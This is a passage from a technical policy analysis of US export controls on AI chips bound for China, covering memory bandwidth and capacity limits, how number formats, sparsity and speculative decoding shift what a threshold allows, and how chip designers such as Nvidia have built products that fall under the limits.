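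IFP reported in April 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s. Each H20 has six stacks of HBM, so these orders would have brought almost 8 million stacks into China. By comparison, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) cites reports that Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the component control took effect. The April 2025 letters closed this gap only for the companies that received them.

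Some companies reportedly also used the exclusion to obtain HBM for Chinese-made chips. In late 2024 and early 2025, according to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. The companies' revenues then returned to normal, and the research firm SemiAnalysis inferred from this that the trade had stopped. This evidence is indirect, and the incentive remains as long as Chinese chipmakers can't get enough HBM of their own.

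### Three ways to cover finished chips

Shortly before news of the letters, IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. The first was to restrict any AI chip designed or marketed for data centres and packaged with HBM that would itself need a licence if sold separately. The second was to add memory bandwidth to the existing measures, TPP and performance density. IFP said the first option would reuse existing definitions and keep the rules simpler, while the second would let BIS set and update thresholds more easily.

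A third option would be to limit the gigabytes of memory on each chip. None of the rules and bills described so far does this, and there appears to be no published proposal for one that would. BIS's January 2026 rule comes closest, but it only requires exporters to report co-packaged DRAM capacity, so an H200 with twice the memory at the same bandwidth would still qualify for case-by-case review.

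The next table compares the three designs. The 90-gigabyte capacity limit is hypothetical and was chosen to cover the H20. It applies to all DRAM attached to the chip. The bandwidth limit is the 1,400 gigabytes per second from the letters. The table does not include exemptions for chips not meant for data centres.

| Chip | DRAM | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Contains controlled HBM | Bandwidth limit | 90 GB limit |
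| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 96 GB, HBM | 4,000 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| H100 | 80 GB, HBM | 3,350 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB, GDDR | 1,792 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| RTX Spark | 128 GB, laptop memory | About 300 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| HTX-301 | 64 GB, DDR5 | 102 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The HBM test and the bandwidth limit give different results only for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that needs a licence anyway because its TPP is about 8,000. The capacity limit misses the H100 but catches the RTX Spark, a laptop and small-desktop chip that has less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth. TPP would cover the H100, but a rule that adds a capacity limit to catch chips like the H20 would need a way to exempt many ordinary computers.

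An inspector can apply an HBM test more easily than a bandwidth test. BIS already treats HBM as a warning sign in its January 2025 due diligence rule. Under earlier guidance, a factory had to look more closely at an order for a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. Under the 2025 rule, BIS presumes that most chips made with advanced processes need a licence unless a trusted company vouches for them. One way to avoid the licence requirement is for an approved packaging company to confirm that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit rises to 35 billion from 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but only for chips without HBM.

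These rules use HBM as a clue that a customer may be understating a chip's performance. HBM would be a cruder test of whether a finished chip needs a licence. IFP's first option sets no minimum amount of HBM, so it would treat a B200 with 8,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth the same as an H20 with 4,000. It would probably also cover the old V100, which the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second does not.

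Testing for the presence of HBM would also tie the rule for finished chips to the control on HBM sold as a component. If BIS raised the density limit above 2 to allow some finished chips with slower HBM, Chinese chipmakers could also buy that HBM as a component. BIS could avoid this by writing a separate limit for finished chips, but the test would then lose the simplicity that makes it attractive. BIS could change a bandwidth limit without affecting the component control.

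### Which gigabytes would count?

A capacity limit would need a definition of a chip's memory. The January 2026 rule defines both kinds of bandwidth but not capacity, and it covers only DRAM inside the package. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes the SN40L, an inference chip from the US company SambaNova, which has 64 gigabytes of HBM in its package and can use up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM outside it as a separate tier for capacity. A limit on memory inside the package would count only the 64 gigabytes. But it would count all 96 gigabytes in Apple's largest current Mac Studio, a desktop computer, because Apple puts ordinary DRAM in the processor's package.

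Counting memory outside the package raises the opposite problem, since that memory isn't a fixed property of the chip. Patel and Singh list memory pooling among the industry's responses to the shortage of fast memory. With pooling, several processors share DRAM over a link and the operator decides how much each one gets, so an exporter couldn't know the amount when shipping the chip.

Outside memory is only a partial substitute for HBM. An H100 can move data from its host computer's memory at about 64 gigabytes per second, so fetching the cache of one 8,000-token sequence takes about 20 milliseconds. That is fast enough to keep a conversation's cache in host memory while the user types and fetch it when they press enter. But a chip generating text must read every active cache at every step. If an H100 kept 12 caches in host memory to match the H20's 19 sequences, fetching them would add about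 245 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 24.

Limiting the total memory at one site would avoid some of these problems. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) suggests such a threshold for a proposed international treaty that would require operators to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer could stay below the registration limit with 50 older A100s, which are about a third as fast but have 80 gigabytes of HBM each. The site would have 4,000 gigabytes, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s, and could train a larger model. Rahman estimates that 625 such sites, linked over the internet, could match the computing power used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

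Rahman proposes also requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of HBM, which would lower the maximum size of an unregistered site from 50 A100s to 16. This threshold covers a whole cluster, so splitting the memory over more chips doesn't get around it, as it could with a limit on each chip. Exceeding it would trigger registration rather than an export ban.

### Cheap memory and slow answers

The HTX-301 in the last row of the table shows how little a per-chip capacity limit would achieve. This inference chip from the Taiwanese company Skymizer uses DDR5, the DRAM in ordinary computers, and a 28-nanometre manufacturing process that is more than a decade old. Each chip has at most 64 gigabytes, but Skymizer puts eight of them on one card for a total of 512 gigabytes, enough to hold DeepSeek-R1. The card has a TPP of only about 470 and a total bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second, well below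 the TPP thresholds and the bandwidth limit in the letters.

Yuan and Long argue that most buyers outside the largest companies need chips with less calculating speed, more memory and deliberately lower bandwidth, because current chips tie memory to calculating speed that small operators can't use. By their count, an H100 has 12.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each gigabyte of memory, and the eight-chip HTX-301 card has about 0.06 trillion. The H20 has about 1.5 trillion by the same measure. Lower bandwidth lets the designer use cheap DRAM instead of HBM, which is in short supply, but it doesn't make the chip more efficient.

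Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits are as follows:

| System | Users at once | Tokens per second per user | Purchase price | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One eight-chip HTX-301 card | 1 | About 16 | $19,000 | $20 |
| Server with four four-chip HTX-301 cards | 2 | 20.3 | $28,000 | $12 |
| Server with eight H100s | 16 | 17 | $350,000 | $21 |
| 96 H100s | Thousands | Not given | About $4.2 million | $0.26 |

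The HTX-301's speeds are ratings rather than measurements, and Yuan and Long thank two Skymizer executives for helping them understand the cards' prices and capabilities. The ratings are at least physically plausible. Generating each token for a single user requires reading about 18.5 gigabytes of weights, so the eight-chip card could produce at most 44 tokens per second. Its rated speed of 16 tokens per second is 36 percent of that maximum. Adiletta and colleagues measured a similar share, 32 percent, on H100s.

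A company or government office that couldn't get HBM could still use cheap DRAM to run a large model privately for a few people at about reading speed. It could also have the model process documents overnight, or use it for chat and coding help where a short wait is acceptable. A single user could keep very long conversations in memory, though answers would slow down as the cache grew.

The $28,000 server would be poorly suited to fast reasoning or to serving the public. At 20.3 tokens per second, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would take about eight minutes. Yuan and Long exclude services with thousands of users and work that needs more than about 20 tokens per second for one user. Generating training data would be possible but expensive. By their figures, matching the output of the 96 H100s would take about 6,600 of these servers, which would cost about $185 million, or 44 times the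 price of the H100s.

A capacity limit might be useful alongside a bandwidth limit. A chip with the H20's 96 gigabytes of memory but only 1,399 gigabytes per second of bandwidth could run the 70-billion-weight Llama with 8,000-token sequences for 19 users at about 15 tokens per second each, or 280 tokens per second in total. Doubling only its memory would let it serve 93 users at about 7 tokens per second each, or 680 in total. A bandwidth limit would allow this change because the bandwidth stays the same. Each answer would be slower, but an operator generating training data would care more about the higher total. However, two of the 96-gigabyte chips could also serve 93 users, each twice as fast, so a capacity limit would mainly force the operator to buy more chips.

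## How do number formats and sparsity change what a threshold means?

The 70-gigabyte model in the earlier examples stores each of its 70 billion weights in one byte. Developers can now store large models in about half a byte per weight with little loss of quality, which nearly doubles how fast a given chip can generate text for one user. A limit in gigabytes per second doesn't adjust for this, so the same limit allows faster text generation as weights take up less memory. TPP includes the bit length, but newer chips complicate its scores too.

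### How TPP scores each format

If a chip does exactly twice as many operations per second whenever the bit length halves, as the H200 does, its TPP is the same in every format.

Newer chips don't follow this pattern. The scores below are calculated from the specifications that Nvidia publishes for its B200 and B300 servers and for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and that AMD publishes for the MI355X. All the scores use dense operations.

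| Chip | 16-bit score | 8-bit score | 6-bit score | 4-bit score | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | 15,832 | 15,832 | None | None | 15,832 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| MI355X | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,600 | 40,400 | 60,600 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 105,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

A chip's TPP is its operations per second multiplied by the bit length, using whichever number format gives the highest result. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* notes that the B300 is 1.5 times as fast as the B200 at 4 bits but no faster at 8 or 16 bits. Its TPP is therefore 50 percent higher, although a buyer who trains models at 8 or 16 bits gets no extra speed. The MI355X runs 6-bit operations as fast as 4-bit ones, so its 6-bit format sets its TPP. This gives it a higher TPP than the B300, even though the B300 does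 a third more 4-bit operations per second.

The number format used to score a chip can decide how BIS reviews its sale. If the B30A were exactly half a B300, it would score 27,000 at 4 bits, above the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000, but only 18,000 at 8 bits. A half-size chip with the B200's slower 4-bit units would score 18,000 in both formats, and its specifications would qualify for case-by-case review.

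BIS defines an operation's bit length as the bit length of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation (an intermediate result that one layer passes to the next), the operation counts as 8-bit. The formula doesn't include the format in which the weights are stored in memory.

A TPP limit also loosens as number formats shrink, since a TPP of 4,800 allows 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. A buyer gets those extra operations only if the designer built 4-bit units into the chip, whereas new software alone can move more numbers per second through the same memory bandwidth.

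### Fewer bytes per token

At a batch size of 1, halving the bytes per weight of a dense model halves the reading time, so a chip just under the 1,400-gigabyte limit in the April 2025 letters can reach these speeds with a 70-billion-weight model, leaving out the KV cache:

| Weight format | Size of the weights | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 140 GB | 10 |
| 8-bit | 70 GB | 20 |
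| 4-bit | 35 GB | 40 |

Real 4-bit formats use slightly more than 4 bits per weight. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible codes, too few to cover the range of a model's weights, so small groups of weights share a scale factor that stretches or shrinks their values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format adds an 8-bit factor for every 16 weights, which makes 4.5 bits per weight and lowers the maximum speed from 40 to about 36 tokens per second. MXFP4, an industry standard, adds an 8-bit factor for every 32 weights, which makes 4.25 bits per weight and lowers the maximum to about 38 tokens per second.

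An H20 running the same model with 16-bit weights generates 29 tokens per second. A chip that complies with the limit can exceed that speed by using 4-bit weights, but 4-bit weights would speed up the H20 by the same factor, to 114 tokens per second. Smaller formats raise the speed the limit allows without narrowing the gap between compliant and restricted chips.

The gain also fades in large batches. An H20 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it has to convert 4-bit weights to 8 bits before multiplying, and its maximum throughput stays at about 2,100 tokens per second in total. With 4-bit weights, it reaches that maximum at a batch size of about 18 instead of 37.

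BIS included bit length in its definition of TPP, but it could not easily do the same for total DRAM bandwidth, because memory delivers bytes the same way whether each holds one weight or two. BIS also can't tell from a datasheet which format a buyer will use, and a chip without 4-bit arithmetic can still store 4-bit numbers. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), for example, describes software that runs models with 4-bit weights on units built for 8-bit integers.

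### What do 4-bit weights cost in quality?

Large models lose very little accuracy when converted from 16 bits to 4. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, in a family of open models, conversion to NVFP4 lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.6 points for the 375-billion-weight model and 1.1 points for the 32-billion-weight model. Small models lost more. In another 4-bit format, the 7-billion-weight model lost 2.1 points and the two smallest lost 5.3 and 6.9. The benchmarks used short prompts, so the losses could be larger on long documents.

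The researchers also varied the precision of the activations in the largest model while keeping the weights at 4 bits. The average over three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations, but the loss disappeared with 8-bit or 16-bit activations. Almost all of the loss therefore came from 4-bit arithmetic, and a buyer can reduce the number of bytes read without it. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) similarly found that an 8-billion-weight Llama with 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations matched or beat its 16-bit version on all three tasks.

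The conversion method still affects accuracy. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) describes two changes to how the software sets scale factors, which together reduced the average accuracy gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10 percent to under 1 percent. Patel and Singh describe an older method that converts a 175-billion-weight model to 3 or 4 bits per weight in a few hours on one GPU. An export limit that assumed 8-bit weights would thus be out of date for any buyer with a large model and a day to convert it.

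### 4-bit KV caches

The KV cache is harder to shrink because small errors in it can change which earlier tokens the model attends to. In *BitDecoding-FP4*, Du, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested the 4-bit cache in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software and found that it lowered a 4-billion-weight model's scores by 8.5 points on average.

Du and colleagues traced the error to several sources. To do attention entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, the chip must also round the query, the set of numbers that the newest token uses to search the cache. This rounding caused 60 percent of the error in the attention scores. On long reasoning texts, nearly 90 percent of the blocks of attention probabilities were so small that their scale factors rounded to zero, and the model ignored the tokens in them. Du and colleagues store each number in the query as the sum of two 4-bit numbers, rescale the probabilities, and even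 out unusually large values in the cache. With these changes, accuracy stayed within 0.5 points of a 16-bit cache in NVFP4 and within 1 point in MXFP4, on models of up to 770 billion weights. It also held up in reinforcement learning rollouts.

Those tests used Nvidia's newest chips, which have 4-bit arithmetic, but older chips are more relevant to export controls. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, a paper from Northeastern University, Zhang (2026) tested a 4-bit cache on an H200, which lacks 4-bit arithmetic. With existing software, decoding was 1.4 to 2.3 times slower than with an 8-bit cache at batch sizes of 8 or more, because the chip used too many instructions to unpack the numbers. New software made decoding 1.12 to 1.64 times faster than with the 8-bit cache, and the memory held 1.63 times as many tokens. At a batch size of 1, decoding was no faster, because most of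 the data read from memory was the model's weights.

Zhang estimates that an H200 can run about 7 instructions for each byte it reads without slowing down. The H20 has about 40 percent fewer processing cores but only 17 percent less bandwidth, so it would manage closer to 5 instructions per byte and would probably gain less from a 4-bit cache. Cutting a chip's TPP by removing cores may therefore also limit how well it can use compressed data.

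Accuracy on five models of 7 to 32 billion weights didn't differ significantly from accuracy with a 16-bit cache. But the accuracy of reasoning models from the Qwen2 family collapsed even with an 8-bit cache until the software kept the first layer's cache at 16 bits. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that a 4-bit cache lowered an 8-billion-weight model's average on a set of long-document tasks by 4.2 points. Every other long-document result for three model sizes stayed within two points of the baseline.

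### Four kinds of sparsity

Sparsity means skipping some of the numbers. Engineers use the word for several techniques, and they affect a threshold in different ways:

| Technique | Operations | Bytes read | Memory capacity needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured weight sparsity | Up to half as many | 25 to 44 percent less for weights, if compressed | Falls with the bytes |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | Far fewer | Far less at small batches, little less at large ones | Unchanged |
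| Sparse attention | Fewer in attention | Less of the KV cache | Unchanged |
| KV cache compression | Similar or more | Less of the KV cache | Smaller cache |

In the usual pattern of structured weight sparsity, called 2:4, at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and the chip skips them. If the software stores only the other two, with 2 bits to mark the position of each, four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36. Four 4-bit weights shrink only from 16 bits to 12, so sparsity saves a smaller share of memory when the weights are already in a small format.

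TPP counts only dense operations, so it ignores this speed-up. Counting sparse operations would double the H200's TPP to about 31,700, well above the January ceiling. The exclusion made sense when few operators used sparsity, since a developer normally had to prune the model and often retrain it. Rubin may change this. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia says that most models can use the chip's new "adaptive sparsity" without changes, and that operators can turn it on with a software setting. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second for inference and 35,000 trillion dense ones for training. Using the sparse figure would raise Rubin's TPP from 140,000 to 200,000.

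That difference is irrelevant for Rubin, which is far above every threshold, but it would matter for a chip with weak dense units and strong sparse ones. The TPP of such a chip could greatly understate its inference speed.

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token.

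For a single user at 8 bits, the chips holding the model read 37 gigabytes per token instead of 671. A bandwidth limit thus allows about 18 times as many tokens per second as it would for a dense model of the same size. Batching changes this, because different tokens go to different experts. If the router picked at random, a batch of B tokens would use this share of the experts in a layer:

share in use = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^B

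The next table applies the formula to the whole model. About 16.5 billion of the weights are used for every token, and the rest belong to the experts.

| Batch size | Experts in use | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 37 GB | 37 GB |
| 8 | 22% | 163 GB | 20 GB |
| 32 | 64% | 434 GB | 14 GB |
| 128 | 98% | 660 GB | 5 GB |

Real routers spread tokens less evenly, so a batch would use somewhat fewer experts than this. Still, a dense model with 37 billion weights would need only 1.2 gigabytes per token at a batch size of 32, less than a tenth as much.

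Mixture-of-experts models therefore stay limited by bandwidth at much larger batch sizes than dense models do. A group of H20s running DeepSeek-V3 would need a batch of about 670 sequences before computation took as long as reading the weights, compared with 37 for a dense model. If a company serves such a model to hundreds of users at once, a bandwidth limit still has a large effect, whereas only TPP would matter for a dense model at the same batch size.

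Estimates of a sparse model's speed can be too low or too high, depending on which weights they count. The formula that Davies and colleagues use for reading time counts all of a model's bytes at every step. For one user of DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips with 4,000 gigabytes per second each, they get 52 tokens per second. Counting only the active weights would raise the ceiling to about 865. The lower figure suits a large batch, and the higher one suits a single user.

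A model with sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens at each step. This saves operations and time spent reading memory, but the data for skipped tokens usually stays in memory because a later token may need it.

Suppose eight chips just under the 1,400-gigabyte limit serve 32 users of the 70-billion-weight Llama, each with 128,000 tokens of context, at 8 bits. The weights and caches take up about 741 gigabytes, and reading all of it limits each user to 15 tokens per second. If the model could read just one sixteenth of each cache, the limit would rise to about 100 tokens per second, though the chips would still need 741 gigabytes of memory. (This leaves out the work of choosing which entries to read.)

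Rubin's version saves fewer memory reads. ServeTheHome reports that the hardware keeps only the tokens that matter and makes the later steps of attention about twice as fast. The chip has to calculate the attention scores to identify those tokens, so it presumably still reads the cached keys.

Developers can compress the KV cache by using smaller number formats or by changing what the model stores. DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention, which combines each token's keys and values into a single short list. Its cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 9 gigabytes at 16 bits, compared with 43 for the 70-billion-weight Llama, but the method requires more calculation per byte.

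An operator can also delete entries that seem unimportant. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) combined deletion with a 4-bit cache. Deleting half the entries and storing the rest at 4 bits shrinks a 16-bit cache to about an eighth of its size. How well this works depends on which entries are deleted. At that setting, two of the selection methods compared averaged 55.1 and 45.7 on the same tasks. Research has since moved to even smaller formats, as in *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026), though it keeps the first 64 and latest 256 tokens at full precision.

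### Speculative decoding

These techniques all reduce the number of bytes a chip reads in each step. Speculative decoding instead produces several tokens per step. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, much as it processes a prompt. The main model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. With the standard acceptance rule, the output has the same probabilities as if the main model had generated every token itself, so quality is unchanged.

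If the main model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model makes k guesses, then on average:

tokens per step = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With four guesses and an 80 percent chance of accepting each, the main model produces an average of 3.36 tokens per pass. If the draft model takes up 1 gigabyte and the chip reads it four times per pass, then the chip reads 74 gigabytes in total, including the 70-gigabyte main model, or about 22 per token. At 1,400 gigabytes per second, one user could get about 64 tokens per second, compared with 20 without the draft model. With 4-bit weights in the main model, the figure would be about 120.

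Decode takes up most of the time in a typical short request, so faster decode speeds up most of the request. Li, Chen and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 in *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024). They found that decode took over 80 percent of the time when prompts were 128 to 256 tokens long and answers were longer than 32 tokens.

The method uses spare computing speed to save bandwidth. The main model processes five positions per sequence to produce 3.36 tokens, so each token takes about 1.5 times as many operations. A chip like the H20, with little TPP to spare, gets the full benefit only up to a batch size of about 7, compared with 59 for an H100. A low TPP limit therefore makes a bandwidth limit harder to get around, which is another reason for a rule to include both.

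Speculative decoding may hardly help a single user of a mixture-of-experts model, because the five positions being checked could each need different experts. If DeepSeek-V3's router picked experts at random, checking all five would require reading about 113 gigabytes, or 34 per token, compared with 37 without speculation. Neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than they would under random routing, so the real gain should be larger. The gain should also be larger at a batch size of 128, where the chips read almost all the experts anyway.

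### What could a threshold-setter do?

Officials could index the limit, lowering it as models need fewer bytes per token. Holding a single user of a dense 70-billion-weight model to 20 tokens per second would require a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second with 8-bit weights and 700 with 4-bit weights. Offsetting speculative decoding as well would require a limit of about 230. That is less than the memory bandwidth of the RTX Spark, a laptop chip, so an index that followed every software improvement would soon cover ordinary computers.

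An index would also have to account for growth in model size, which can offset the savings from smaller number formats. A dense model with 140 billion weights at 4 bits needs as many bytes per token as one with 70 billion at 8 bits. A developer who moves from the smaller model to the larger one gets the same speed under the limit, although the quality of the answers may improve.

A second option is to base the limit on a reference workload. Officials would have to specify the model, number format and decoding method, because a chip with 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth reaches 10 tokens per second with 16-bit weights and about 120 with 4-bit weights and speculative decoding. TPP already uses the highest-scoring format. A workload test could similarly assume the fastest software that keeps accuracy within, say, one point of the 16-bit model, which on present evidence would mean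 4-bit weights for large models. The workload should also include a mixture-of-experts model in a large batch, since a dense model alone would understate how far a bandwidth limit reaches.

The third option is to leave the limit alone and accept the drift. Whether this is reasonable depends on the limit's purpose. If the aim is to keep Chinese buyers a certain distance behind American ones, software that speeds up both groups' chips does little harm. The hardware gap is growing anyway. An H100 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a chip at the limit, and a Rubin has almost 14 times. If the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as running fast reasoning models for many users, each improvement weakens a fixed limit. The drift from weight formats should at least slow down. Going from 16 bits to 4 made the weights four times smaller, and going all the way to 1 bit would shrink them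 only by another factor of four.

BIS could also combine these options by using a reference workload internally to decide when a limit needs changing, and publishing the limit in gigabytes per second. Exporters could still check a chip against the limit using its datasheet, and officials would have a reason for the limit they chose.

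## How could chip designers build around a memory limit?

The simplest lawful way around a limit on each chip's memory bandwidth is to sell more chips. Nvidia designed a card for China that stays just below the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second in the April 2025 letters. Three of these cards together can read memory slightly faster than one H20 and cost about twice as much. Designers could also keep a model's weights in SRAM, which doesn't count toward the limit, or do calculations inside the memory. But the main SRAM-based AI chips on sale have too much TPP to avoid a licence, and no company appears to sell DRAM that can do calculations for running large models.

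### Replacing HBM with GDDR

Nvidia first responded to the letters by giving up HBM. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (May 2025) reported that a card planned for China would switch from HBM to GDDR7, the newest graphics memory. The resulting RTX 6000D (called the RTX Pro 6000D in some reports) began shipping that September. It is a cut-down version of the RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia lists the full card's bandwidth as 1,792 gigabytes per second.

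CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025) gives the RTX 6000D's bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had published no formal specifications, and an earlier report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market*, gave around 1,100.

A teardown supports the higher bandwidth figure of 1,398 gigabytes per second over the lower one of 1,100. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown* reports that the card has a 448-bit memory bus, meaning 448 data connections, compared with 512 on the full card. The export limit covers chips with 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The narrower bus would carry 1,568 at the full card's speed of 28 gigabits per second per connection, and exactly 1,400 at 25 gigabits. A bandwidth of 1,398 therefore implies that Nvidia removed an eighth of the connections and ran the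 rest at just under 25 gigabits per second. To get down to 1,100, it would have had to run them at less than 20, which is unusually slow for GDDR7.

Nvidia slowed the second RTX 5090 D gaming card by reducing the number of memory connections rather than the speed of each one. Leaked specifications in 3DTested's *Nvidia reportedly plans new RTX 5090 DD variant for China* show 384 connections, each running at the full 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,344 gigabytes per second.

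The narrower bus also reduced the RTX 6000D's memory capacity. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* reports four fewer memory chips than on the full card, for a total of 84 gigabytes. The card can still hold the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples and run it at about 20 tokens per second for one user, or 35 percent of the H20's speed.

Chinese companies showed little interest. Two people familiar with procurement told Reuters, in a report carried by CP24, that some large firms had decided not to order the card because it was expensive for what it did. In tests, it was slower than the RTX 5090, which Nvidia can't sell in China but unofficial dealers offered for less than half the card's price. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were also waiting to see whether they could get the H20 or the more powerful B30A.

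The prices explain much of this. An RTX 6000D costs around $7,000 and provides 200 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per $1,000. An H20 costs $10,000 to $12,000 and provides 330 to 400. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* gives a price of $3,500 for an unofficial RTX 5090, which works out to over 500.

It's hard to tell how the card would have sold in an open market, because shortly after the Reuters report, China barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. Analysts had expected the card to sell much better, and JPMorgan forecast that Nvidia would produce about 1.5 million of them in the second half of 2025. Together, those cards would have had as much memory bandwidth as 520,000 H20s.

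A single RTX 6000D complies with the bandwidth limit and generates text much more slowly than an H20, which is the limit's purpose. No new definition would exclude it, so BIS could only lower the limit, and Nvidia could then remove a few more memory connections to comply.

### Several cards in place of one H20

A buyer can recover the lost bandwidth by splitting a model across several cards. The table compares three RTX 6000Ds with one H20 and with two H20s, which together cost about as much as the three cards. It assumes 8-bit weights and leaves out the time the chips spend exchanging results.

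| | Three RTX 6000Ds | One H20 | Two H20s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $21,000 | $10,000–12,000 | $20,000–24,000 |
| Total memory | 252 GB | 96 GB | 192 GB |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | 4,194 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Tokens per second, one user | 60 | 57 | 114 |
| 8,000-token sequences that fit | 138 | 19 | 93 |
| Total tokens per second, memory full | 2,300 | 800 | 3,880 |

Three of the cards together serve a single user as fast as one H20 and produce far more in total, because they have room for more KV caches. This assumes the model splits evenly across three cards, but its 8 groups of keys and values per layer don't divide by three, so an operator would probably use four. For the same money, H20s would still be nearly twice as fast for one user and produce about 70 percent more in total.

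The cards have no NVLink, so they have to exchange results over PCIe or a network adapter, which makes the comparison somewhat worse for them. With 138 sequences, each card would send about 0.48 gigabytes per step. At 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, that would add 7.5 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step and lower the total to about 2,050 tokens per second.

With a single user, the cards exchange very little data, so the delay in starting each exchange matters more. The 70-billion-weight Llama needs 160 exchanges per token. If each took 10 microseconds to start, the delay would add 1.6 milliseconds per token and slow three cards from 60 tokens per second to 55. Matching the bandwidth of eight H20s would take 23 cards. They could read the weights in 2.2 milliseconds, so the same delay would cut their speed by more than 40 percent. The workaround is therefore better suited to ordinary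 serving than to very fast answers.

Nvidia could have given the card faster links without needing a licence. If the card uses the same PCIe connection as the RTX 5090, its counted interconnect bandwidth is 128 gigabytes per second. The limit on combined memory and interconnect bandwidth would allow about 170 more, enough to more than double the speed at which cards exchange data.

BIS used performance density to close a similar gap for TPP, and it could also limit memory bandwidth per square millimetre of processor. The H20 has about 4.9 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and an H20 cut into three smaller chips would have the same. A limit of 3 would cover the smaller chips but not the RTX 6000D, the only large product to use this route so far. The RTX 6000D has only about 1.9 because its die measures around 750 square millimetres.

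A limit on the total memory bandwidth in one place would work better. The November 2026 rule on remote access already sets such a limit for TPP, equivalent to about 758 H200s. Those chips have a combined DRAM bandwidth of about 3.6 million gigabytes per second. If that figure became a second limit, about 2,600 RTX 6000Ds would count as "significant" computing power, however modest each card is. BIS would have to extend the limit to data centres in China and would need to know where the cards go after sale.

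Designers could also exploit a gap in the definitions. BIS measures DRAM bandwidth for "the IC" (integrated circuit) and doesn't count links within a package as interconnect bandwidth. If "the IC" means one die, a designer could put three processor dies in a package, give each its own memory just under the limit, and connect them with very fast links. BIS would probably reject that reading, since Nvidia's B200 consists of two large dies. It could easily settle the matter by requiring exporters to add up the DRAM bandwidth of every processor in a package.

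### Keeping the weights in SRAM

A designer can also avoid DRAM by keeping a model's weights in SRAM, as the American company Groq does. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second, 20 times the H20's, according to the company's specification sheet (Groq, 2024).

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in late 2025 in a deal worth $17 billion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*. The first product to result is the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), which Nvidia sells in racks of 256 called LPX. Cerebras, another American company, goes further by making one processor out of an entire silicon wafer. It advertises 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for its WSE-3.

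| | First Groq chip | Groq 3 LPU | Cerebras WSE-3 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory for weights | 0.23 GB SRAM | 0.5 GB SRAM | 44 GB SRAM | 96 GB DRAM |
| Bandwidth of that memory (TB/s) | 80 | 150 | 21,000 | 4 |
| TPP | 6,000 | About 9,600 | 200,000 or more | 2,368 |
| Chips needed for 70 GB of weights | 305 | 140 | 2 | 1 |

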